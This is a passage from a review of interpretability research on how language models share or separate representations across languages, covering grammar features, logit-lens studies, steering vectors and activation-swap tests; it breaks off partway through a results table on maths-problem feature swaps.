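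Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did, by more than a factor of two according to Anthropic's summary for general readers. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs that don't share an alphabet. Comparing two models can't establish a trend, though, particularly as they may differ in training data as well as size.

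A high overlap doesn't show which kinds of content the languages share. To find that out, researchers have to choose a kind of content and look for its features in many languages.

### Number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use the same features for grammar in different languages. They studied two models with public weights: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. Using annotated sentences in those 23 languages, they trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language on activations from layer 16, the middle of the model. They also trained sparse autoencoders at that layer.

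They then had to find out which SAE features each probe relied on. Changing the features one at a time would take a separate run for each, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from slopes. If m is the probe's score and a is a feature's activation, then

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

where a_clean and a_patch are the feature's values on the original text and on a contrasting one. Suppose that a small increase in a feature raises the score at a rate of 0.3 per unit, and that the feature's value differs by 2 between the texts. The estimated effect is then 0.6. Because the slope can change along the way, Brinkmann and colleagues measured it at ten or so points between the two values.

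A small number of features accounted for most of the effect, so the researchers compared only the 32 most influential features for each probe across languages. For the same grammatical concept, the Jaccard overlap between two lists reached 50%, or about 21 shared features. That would practically never happen by chance in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features. The overlap was higher for concepts found in more languages, such as number.

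One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the languages that have it. These presumably include Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Russian, so the feature probably doesn't depend on one alphabet.

Overlap might also arise because some features influence the probes for every concept. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the multilingual features for different concepts and found a mean overlap of 13.9%. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was 40.6%, perhaps because many languages mark gender and number with a single word ending. The features are therefore mostly specific to one concept, but some represent combinations of grammatically linked concepts.

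Brinkmann and colleagues trained the dictionaries mainly on English text, which may have exaggerated the sharing between languages. To check the dictionaries, they replaced Llama's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text remained, compared with setting the activations to zero. About 93% remained for English and French but 81% for Chinese, so the comparison between languages leaves out more of what the model represents in Chinese.

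Next, they deleted features and measured the accuracy of the probes. Deleting every feature that was on the lists for at least two languages lowered the average for Llama to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The second result matters because the full set could include features specific to two similar languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. However, they had selected the features for their influence on the probes, so deleting them was bound to lower the probes' accuracy. The experiment shows that probes in different languages rely on many of the same features, but it doesn't show that the model does.

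They tested whether the model uses the features when it translates. For each of tense, number and gender, they chose one feature and set it to a multiple of its highest recorded activation while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't have it. Then they fed the translation back into the unedited model and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past. In tests on 64 sentences per setting, editing one feature often changed the label, though for some concepts it often didn't. Edits to one concept rarely affected the others.

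This is good evidence that single features can control grammar in more than one language, but it covers four languages, not 23. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the strength of the edit for each concept and language, and strong edits sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe seemed to have little effect on what the model wrote, so an auditor who chose features only by their effect on a probe could pick ones that barely influence the model's output.

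### Where English and Chinese circuits divide

A model could use the same feature for two languages but process it with different components. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the components directly, mainly attention heads. They first tested models on completing sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". This task works almost identically in English and Chinese, and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, nearly always gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in both languages.

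Zhang and colleagues counted how often each head made a sizeable contribution across 50 examples per language. The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English task and an unrelated English one. Some heads therefore seem to contribute whatever the task, so the higher correlation alone doesn't prove that the two languages share a circuit. To test this further, they replaced the outputs of individual heads and traced the effects. For the most part, the same heads had the same functions in both languages. Some detected that a name had appeared twice, others steered attention away from that name, and others copied the remaining name to the output.

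GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, and a separately trained Chinese model of the same design and size turned out to use much the same method. There were some differences. For example, GPT-2 had heads that suppressed the correct name, while the Chinese model had one that suppressed the repeated name. Two models can therefore arrive at a similar procedure without sharing any components, so only a comparison within one model, like the one in BLOOM, can show that both languages use the same heads.

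The second task used a difference between English and Chinese grammar. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English needs "walked", while the corresponding Chinese verb doesn't change. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with a strong focus on English and Chinese, removing three attention heads that copy the verb pushed the correct verb down the model's ranking of possible next words by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.

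Two other heads, which favour past-tense words, were often active in English but not in Chinese. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, English present-tense verbs rose by an average of 83 places in the model's ranking, so these heads seem to suppress the wrong form. Removing the last few feed-forward layers had a larger effect. In English, the model had preferred the past form to the present 97% of the time, which fell to 47%, about what guessing would give. The share of prompts on which the correct verb was the model's first choice fell from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. The Chinese share started lower and had less room to fall, but it could still have fallen by a similar proportion.

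Sharing can therefore stop partway through a task, where the two grammars differ. The evidence comes from models with roughly half a billion parameters and covers one pair of languages and two tasks.

### Features that mark one language

The easiest way to find features that represent a language itself is to look for ones that are frequent in that language and uncommon in others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* used a method called SAE-LAPE to search about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, across 15 languages. A feature qualified if it was frequent in one language and active less than half as often in each of the others.

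The search found 540 such features, mostly in the middle to late layers, and their distribution was similar in two Gemma 2 models. The strict frequency requirement keeps the count low, so the low count doesn't show that language-specific features are rare.

Interventions showed that the 540 features affect what the model does. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppressing one language's features mostly raised the perplexity of text in that language, with English as an exception. Strengthening them had little effect on that language but could disrupt the others, and it made the model more likely to write in the chosen language. Some of the code it produced this way had comments in the new language but kept the programming keywords in English. The strongest settings also made more of the output incoherent.

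A "language-specific" feature can still activate on other languages. One of the Turkish features also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Automatic labels can mislead too. The paper describes one Thai feature as recognising the word "Thailand", but to be eligible, the feature had to be active in at least 98% of the Thai examples. The label can't describe most of that activity, and probably fits only the strongest cases.

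The paper also examined frequent features shared by several languages. Those shared by nine to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while those shared by two to eight had a pattern like that of the language-specific features. This partly disagrees with the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the first layers were highly language-specific. The difference may come from what each study counted. SAE-LAPE only measures whether a feature is frequent in many languages, so an early feature for commas would count as widely shared. In the Haiku study, such a feature wouldn't make translations stand out from the baseline, because it would also be active on unrelated paragraphs. The models and dictionaries also differed, and neither study establishes which explanation is right.

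### Is the feature for Hindi or for its letters?

A feature active mainly on Hindi text might respond to the language or just to its script, Devanagari. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, published in April 2026, separated the two by converting sentences from non-Latin scripts into Latin letters while keeping the words and their order. The researchers listed the neurons and SAE features that marked each language in its usual script, did the same for the converted text, and compared the lists.

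The Jaccard overlap between the two lists was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with the English list was close to zero. Hindi in Latin letters therefore activated a set of language markers that matched neither ordinary Hindi nor English. Even removing the accents from the Latin version of Hindi changed most of the list. Tokenization must account for some of this in the first layers, but the separation continued well past them. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at only about 0.3, near layer 9, and the overlap for SAE features stayed low in all layers.

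Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the original and shuffled lists often exceeded 0.7. SAE features for several languages written in Latin letters were less stable, perhaps because the script alone doesn't distinguish those languages.

SAE-LAPE's 98% threshold selects features that depend on script, as expected, because script is one of the few things that every sentence in a language has in common. The threshold is also a sharp cutoff. A feature active in 99% of Hindi sentences in Devanagari and 95% of those in Latin letters would be on only one list and would count as a difference. The overlap scores therefore probably make the change between scripts look more complete than it is, although a few borderline features couldn't explain near-zero overlap by themselves.

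The researchers also checked whether the language markers differed between scripts only because the models couldn't read the converted text. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B translated this text substantially better than smaller models did, yet their markers still differed. A model that can translate Hindi from either script must be able to get the meaning from both, so separate markers don't imply that it represents the meaning separately.

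The paper concludes that the units least affected by surface changes are the most important for generating text, but its interventions support this only in part. One experiment replaced neuron activations on Hindi text with their averages on English text, and vice versa. On Hindi text, this multiplied perplexity by only 1.05 for the neurons that marked Hindi in both scripts, and by 0.31 for those that marked it only in Devanagari, which the paper attributes to the model switching to English. On English text, the multipliers were 0.95 and 1.50. Replacing the neurons that didn't depend on script therefore had the smaller effect, either because their values are similar in both languages or because they don't matter much.

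The word-order experiment supports the conclusion better. Zeroing the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied the perplexity of Hindi text by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. For English, the figures were 1.12 and 0.95.

### Do the findings conflict?

They conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies looked at different features in different parts of different models.

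| Study | Models | Where it looked | Languages | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All layers, through a cross-layer transcoder | English, French, Chinese | Features that lead to an antonym; features active on translated paragraphs |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Aya-23-8B | Residual stream at layer 16 | 23, with edits in four | Features that influence grammar probes |
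| Zhang and colleagues | BLOOM-560M, Qwen2-0.5B, two single-language models | Attention heads and late feed-forward layers | English, Chinese | Components that affect a name or a verb form |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 | Feed-forward outputs in all layers | 15 | Features frequent in one language and much less so in others |
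| *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* | Llama and Gemma models from 1B to 9B | Feed-forward layers | Languages in Latin, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Chinese and other scripts | Neurons and features that mark a language |

The first study could find a feature for smallness, but the frequency requirement ruled this out in the last two. The antonym circuit has some features that represent the meaning and others that track the output language, so the same model can have shared features for "opposite" and separate ones for French and Chinese. The April 2026 paper similarly describes its results as complementing the evidence for shared concepts, with language-neutral components existing alongside script-specific ones.

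The studies also largely agree that later layers are more language-specific. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, overlap between translations falls towards the output. The language-specific features that SAE-LAPE finds are mostly in the middle to late layers, and the parts of Qwen2-0.5B that handle only English tense are near the end. A feature that an auditor finds in English is most likely to carry over to other languages if it comes from the middle layers, though these contain language-specific features too.

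Researchers disagree about how far these results extend. The April 2026 paper says that multilingual models organise their representations around surface form, but its evidence comes from units selected because they mark a language. The gender feature in Llama-3-8B, which seems to work across several scripts, is hard to reconcile with that broader claim. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs the crucial step of a computation independently of language is also limited, because it comes from a few simple prompts in three widely used languages.

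The missing experiment would test whether features for particular meanings, such as smallness, stay active when the same sentence is written in another script. Serbian would suit this test because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so neither version would be artificial.

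## Is the shared space built around English?

English words are the default output in Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym circuit, and many large models learn from far more English than any other language. Their shared representations could therefore be English representations that other languages borrow. Researchers have defended three positions:

- The model works in English. It turns a French prompt into the representation that an English one would have produced, chooses an English answer, and translates it at the end.
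- The model works in a language-neutral space that lies nearest to English.
- A shared space needs no dominant language. It also forms when the training text is balanced or contains no English.

The last two claims are compatible because one describes models trained mostly on English and the other describes what sharing requires. If the first claim were right, an auditor who understood how a model processes English would already understand most of what it does in other languages.

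### Reading a middle layer as words

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads an activation from a middle layer as a prediction of the next word. A model normally makes this prediction only after its last layer. It compares the final activation h with an output vector u_t for every token t in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h)

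Activations have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply this formula at an earlier layer and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). The Chinese answers and their English equivalents were all single tokens, so the researchers could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" directly.

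In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, although the task was to translate from French, German or Russian into Chinese. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The result was much the same when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involved no translation.

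Wendler and colleagues didn't accept the first position, although this result seems to support it strongly. They also measured how closely activations align with the output vectors as a whole, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%. The activations scored about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Much of each activation therefore pointed in directions that hardly affect the next word, where the model could store information about the context or the target language. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

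### Does the lens favour English?

The lens can make an activation look English even when it contains nothing specific to English. Suppose activations have just two coordinates, one for the concept of largeness and one for language, with English positive and French negative. Let the output vector for "large" be (1.0, 0.5) and the one for "grand" be (0.6, −0.8). A neutral activation of (4, 0) gives "large" a score of 4.0 and "grand" a score of 2.4, so the lens makes "large" about five times as probable. If a later layer changes the activation to (4, −3), the scores become 2.5 and 4.8, and "grand" is about ten times as probable as "large". The lens would show English turning into French, although the activation never had an English component. This happens because the output vector for "large" is better aligned with the concept than the one for "grand", and Wendler and colleagues suggest that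 English words have the same advantage in Llama-2.

The vocabulary may add to the bias. Many non-English words are split into several tokens, so they have no output vector of their own. When Llama-2 only had to repeat a word, English still came first for most languages, but Chinese rose alongside English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues think this might be because every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. The results also depend on which words are counted. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, so a language doesn't score low just because the model prefers a different synonym.

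A variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction to each layer's activation so that it resembles the final layer's. Because the correction is trained to match the model's final state, it could learn to turn an English intermediate state into the French answer, which would hide the English state that researchers are trying to detect. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

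In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared both lenses with a third method that ignores the output vocabulary, using the same activations. For each layer, this method learns which region of activation space each language's text tends to occupy, then estimates which language's region a new activation belongs to. On exam questions in languages other than English, the ordinary logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did, especially between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. For Apertus, the most multilingual model family in the comparison, the logit lens and the region method both gave English little weight.

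The region method has the opposite weakness. It learns what French text looks like at each layer, so it could label a representation French because of a small remaining trace, even if the model had converted everything else into an English format. Neither result establishes how much of a model's processing happens in English, but they do show that a percentage from the logit lens doesn't measure that share.

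Researchers can still use the lens to compare models. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation test with language pairs that excluded English. Llama-2 often gave the English word a fairly high probability. The more multilingual Aya-23 did so less, and Apertus less still. The English signal therefore varies between models, probably because of their training data, though the models also differ in other ways.

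### Which words pass through English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four larger models each write 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. This is closer to ordinary use of a language model than a translation exercise with one correct answer. For every word a model wrote, they checked whether the logit lens had shown its English equivalent in an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil".

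In this sense, 71% of Mandarin words passed through English in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because Dutch, for example, shares some spellings with English, such as "water", and the lens output doesn't show which language the word belongs to. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but articles and prepositions seldom did in Llama and Aya. This makes sense because choosing between "le" and "la" requires the gender of the French noun, which the English "the" does not mark.

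The lens's bias affects these percentages, so the second experiment is more important. Schut and colleagues made steering vectors, which push a model towards a topic when added to its activations. A vector for love, for example, is the activation for "love" minus the activation for "hate". They built vectors for 72 words in five languages and counted a success when the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors made from the language of the prompt and output.

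Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. This assumes that the vectors are equally accurate estimates of the concept. A model that handles English best might give a more accurate vector for "animal" from ten English sentences than from ten Dutch ones, even if it stores the concept in a language-neutral form. The experiment is therefore evidence against a space that treats all languages alike, but it doesn't show whether the space is built around English or is neutral and reached most reliably from English text.

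Another of their tests fits the neutral version better. They blended a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and in another language, then had the model complete the phrase from the blend. Accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, so blending preserved the fact and mainly changed the language of the answer. The model answered most often in English.

### When another language dominates

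If English is special only because models see so much of it, a model trained mainly on Chinese should favour Chinese. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines meaning from sight, sound and language. The hypothesis is that texts with the same meaning have similar activations in a model's middle layers, and that where one language dominates training, those activations lie close to that language's words.

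For the first part, they compared 5,260 English sentences with their professional Chinese translations. They measured the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of each pair and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. Translations were more similar than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, for Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

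In the second part, Llama-3 processed the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. After layer 17 and until layer 31, close to the end, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word that followed. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern on English text, with the lens favoring Chinese in the middle layers and English only near the end.

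The reversal shows that neither the network design nor the lens favours English as such. The lens could still mislead, since a model trained mainly on Chinese might also learn output vectors that make neutral activations look Chinese. BLOOM is more informative because translations were most alike in its middle layers even though no language clearly dominated there. The tokens nearest to its activations in those layers were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, so the lens can fail to find any language in a space that several languages share.

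Wu and colleagues found similar effects outside ordinary language. In Llama-3, the activation for "5+3" was closer to the activation for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, although the two share no symbols or number words. The shared space may therefore extend well beyond translation, though similar activations are the weakest evidence that a representation is shared.

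### Training with less English, or none

Baichuan-2, BLOOM and Llama-3 differ in much more than their mix of languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (November 2025, revised February 2026) controlled the mix. The researchers trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. The researchers also trained four smaller models, with four layers and about 68 million parameters each, on simple children's stories translated into all five languages.

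They then used the entropy score, which is high for features active equally often in all languages. In every 12-layer model, average entropy was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. The low entropy in the first layers partly reflects spelling, because many features in the first layer respond to a single token, and most tokens belong to one language or a few. The 4-layer models had about the same entropy in every layer.

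Attribution graphs for the models trained on English showed similar results. For a list of seasons or weekdays, several languages shared groups of features in the middle layers. For prepositions, the features were mostly specific to one language, which fits Schut and colleagues' result for small grammatical words. Some graphs from the model trained on 90% English lacked the late group of English features, so even that model didn't always use English words as an intermediate step.

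#### Why other languages still do worse

The models do better in English even when all five languages have equal shares of the training text, which is puzzling if the middle layers are shared. The paper gives three reasons.

Tokenization is the first problem for Arabic. The researchers trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, but it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.53 for English, and split Arabic words in unhelpful places. For example, it split the word for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The model uses up to its first three layers to put such words back together.

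Some groups of features in the middle layers are also weak or missing. When the model trained on 90% English text was asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", it lacked a group of features connecting men and women that was active for most other languages. Artificially adding this group made the model answer correctly. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 and suppressed the features that copied "men" from the prompt, so the result shows that the group can produce the right answer, but not that its absence was the only problem.

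The third weakness is in the last layers, where features that turn meaning into words of a particular language are too faint. The researchers trained the model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and found that the features that changed most were in the late layers. They didn't do the same with English, so some of this change may occur with further training in any language.

#### Is sharing an architectural property?

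The paper calls the shared space "a fundamental architectural property". The model trained without English is good evidence for the narrower claim that features can become multilingual without English. The model's small size hardly matters for this claim, because one example is enough to show that it can happen.

The paper doesn't have enough evidence for the broader claim. Its 12-layer models differ in training data but all have the same architecture. The pattern disappeared in the 4-layer models, and the paper suggests that a model needs a minimum size to show it. But the 4-layer models were also trained on much simpler text, so it's unclear which difference was responsible.

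For the model trained without English, the evidence is also only an entropy curve, which can't show whether features have the same meaning across languages such as Arabic and French. No model was trained mostly on French or Arabic, so the experiment can't show whether another dominant language would take over English's role, though results from Baichuan-2 suggest that it would.

Another of the paper's results should not count as evidence. The paper reports that 77% to 89% of one language's specific features are also specific to another, and concludes that languages converge on English. But it defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages only if each accounts for exactly half of those sequences, so the definition can't produce overlaps this large.

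The small size of the models also limits the study. The vocabulary has 119,547 tokens with 768 numbers each, which takes up about 92 million of the 178 million parameters and leaves roughly 86 million for everything else. Llama-3.2-1B, the one larger model in the study, had a similar curve apart from a jump in the last layer, which the researchers attribute to how they trained its transcoder. They warn that models with more than 10 billion parameters may behave differently. It is unclear whether larger models share more or less between languages. Schut and colleagues think smaller models share more, while Anthropic found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

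### When does a model settle on a language?

If a model works in English and translates at the end, it should settle on the content of an answer before it settles on any language other than English. Qian and Scherrer mapped this order with their patches at the last prompt token, which separate a change of language from a transfer of content. They found the same order in three models:

| Model | Layers | Patch can switch output to English | Patch can supply content | Patch can switch to another specific language |
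|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The switch to English was sudden in Gemma but built up over several layers in Llama. In Gemma, 68% to 94% of outputs were in English when the donor came from a translation into English. Switching to other languages happened later and failed more often. At the best layer, the output was in Chinese instead of Khmer 44% of the time, and in Russian instead of Ukrainian only 8% of the time. Content may also reach the last position only at layer 17 because the model first processes it at earlier tokens, which these patches didn't change.

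Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as an English default that comes before content. The patches show only that the model settles on English earlier than on Russian or Chinese. They don't by themselves prove that a translation into Russian passes through an English default, because the donors that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The early signal also seems to include other languages that are written in Latin letters and have plenty of training text.

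In a logit lens check on Gemma translating into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. In a translation into Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed at 10% or less until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. However, both translations started from English sentences, so the English words may partly come from the source text. Repeating the check on a translation from Chinese into Russian would show whether English still appears when neither the prompt nor the translation contains it.

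### Which positions survive?

Chinese has the same role in Baichuan-2 that English has in other models, so models in general don't work in English. The model trained without English shows that multilingual features don't require it, and BLOOM shows that representations of translations can become similar without a dominant language. The narrower claim that models trained mostly on English work in English is false for articles and prepositions in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, but may still be true for nouns and verbs. Llama-2's "flower" result doesn't settle the question, because a neutral space near English would also produce it.

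The steering results and the layer map both count against a space equally close to every language, at least in the English-heavy models. Both are compatible with a neutral space that leans towards English, and that position fits the most evidence for these models. The third position holds as a claim about what sharing requires, but it has been tested only in small or older models. None of these results shows that a model uses a French feature in the same way as its English counterpart, even where the two look alike.

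## Are features that look shared interchangeable in use?

A feature affects a model's output only through how later layers use it, so a French feature can closely resemble an English one and still have a different effect. To test whether two features are interchangeable, researchers replace the feature values in one language's run with those from the other's and check whether the model behaves as it did before.

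### Why similar activations can do different jobs

Suppose the English activation is (10, 1) and the French one is (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so they would look nearly identical by most similarity scores. But if the next layer uses only the second number, copying the French activation into the English run reverses whatever that number controls. Later layers have the same weights in both languages, but which heads and features respond depends on the context, so different parts of an activation may matter in English and French.

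Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. Such a network turns an input x into the hidden activation W₁x and then the output W₂W₁x. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden activations but different outputs. Conversely, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix, can badly distort the hidden activations without changing the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different representational geometry, and that this freedom grows with the number of excess parameters.

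Representational similarity is better evidence of similar function when it is nearly perfect. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the probability of similar function approached 1 as representational similarity, by the paper's own measure, approached 1. Lower similarity gives no such assurance, though representations with low similarity often had similar function too.

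Even a very clear representation may have little effect where researchers find it. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the geometry of number representations was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but patching those layers changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. Qian and Scherrer studied closely related languages in Gemma 3 4B and found that 50 SAE features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91% to 95% of the direction that separates Norwegian Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian. Editing features from this set at the last prompt token didn't switch the language. Copying the whole activation switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch. The decision may depend on other token positions. An auditor can therefore use similarity to choose where to test, but not to predict what an intervention will do.

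### How to read a swap test

A swap test uses KL divergence to measure how far the edited run's next-token probabilities move, and compares the result with swaps from unrelated and random donors. Suppose the unedited run gives a full stop a probability of 0.8 and the word "so" 0.2. If the matching donor changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.03. If an unrelated donor changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.33. The matching donor's small divergence is evidence of interchangeability mainly because the unrelated donor's is much larger. A count of successes can obscure this difference in size. For example, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* counts a patch as successful if it raises the probability of the donor's answer by any amount.

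The layer also affects how to interpret a successful patch. In Qian and Scherrer's reading test, patches at the final layer gave 99% accuracy in Qwen3.5 9B and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B, while patches from unrelated donors gave about 25% and 23%. But by the final layer, the donor activation already contains the chosen letter, and the options were A to D in every language. These patches may therefore copy only the answer letter, which requires much less sharing than copying the meaning of a passage.

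In a harder test, Qian and Scherrer took sentences that Gemma translated into English poorly from one language, such as Kashmiri, and well from another, such as Hindi. At layer 17, a donor from the better translation of the same sentence raised the score by 1.8 points out of 100, while an unrelated donor lowered it by 2.4. The model could therefore use some content from the other source language, but the benefit was small.

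### Averaging a concept over several languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) designed a swap that should fail if a model always ties a concept to a particular language. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the word for "book" from German into Italian and the other to translate the word for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

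Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16 it gave the Italian word for "lemon", "limone", and after that the Italian word for "book", "libro". The model seems to determine the output language before the concept. However, this order would fit both separate representations of concept and language and a combined representation that the model translates separately for each pair of languages.

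To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for the same concept over several languages. If the activation for a concept in language i is z_concept + z_i, the average over k languages is

z_concept + (1/k) Σ z_i

Averaging the representations across languages keeps the concept at full strength while blending the language-specific components. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would mix incompatible representations, and translation should get worse.

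To compute the average, they used five prompts that translated a word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean, respectively. They averaged the activations at the word's last token and inserted the averages at the corresponding token of a French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer up to about 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for the donor concept. The average worked better than activations from a single language pair. Unlike the antonym edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these patches didn't need amplification.

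To test whether averaging over languages helps only by removing noise from individual prompts, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations from five German-to-Italian prompts for the same word with different examples, and found no improvement. They suggest that averaging over languages works like a majority vote, because the model may represent a word poorly in one language but well in the others. Averaging over languages also helped in five more models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also write good definitions from the averaged activations, so they contained more than a cue for one translated word.

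This is strong evidence for a language-neutral component, though a language-specific component could exist alongside it. Averaging five language-specific parts that are equally large and unrelated produces a combined part 1/√5, or about 45%, as large as each original. The concept could then become easier to use even if each language had originally added a lot of its own information. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), probes still identified the language almost perfectly after the researchers removed the directions they had estimated to represent language, which is another reason to doubt a clean separation.

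One of the five donor prompts also contained the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce, which may explain some of the improvement. *When Meanings Meet* avoids this problem by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the donors. Across 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, patched translations were about as accurate as unpatched ones or better for most language pairs, starting early in training. The gains were largest when the output was English, and smaller for Russian than for Chinese.

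Native speakers who checked the outputs found that some of the gains didn't reflect better translation. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the average changed the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the test set. The other languages don't share the French ambiguity, so averaging favoured the meaning they had in common. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English instead of writing "tower". For the rarest words, patching worsened translations from French and Spanish.

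On this evidence, an auditor can assume that models like these represent common nouns in a form that works across several languages. A direction averaged over languages may also be a better starting point than one from English alone, but averaging can remove a meaning found in only one language. The experiments mostly used single nouns, many of them easy to picture, so they don't show that more complex concepts, such as an intention to deceive, transfer as well.

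### Swapping features in maths problems

In a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bogdanov and Huang applied the swap test to longer reasoning. They gave five models 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 202 for Qwen3-4B but only 60 for Llama-3.2-3B. The results therefore cover only successful reasoning, but an auditor may worry more about languages in which the model does badly.

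They found three profiles, based on how many of the 128 active features two languages shared. They also trained a second dictionary, the geometry-invariant SAE, at each layer to make features more alike across languages.

| Model | Profile | Features shared in the ordinary dictionary | Average rise in CKA with the new dictionary | Layers where interchangeability improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Convergent: sharing rises with depth | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
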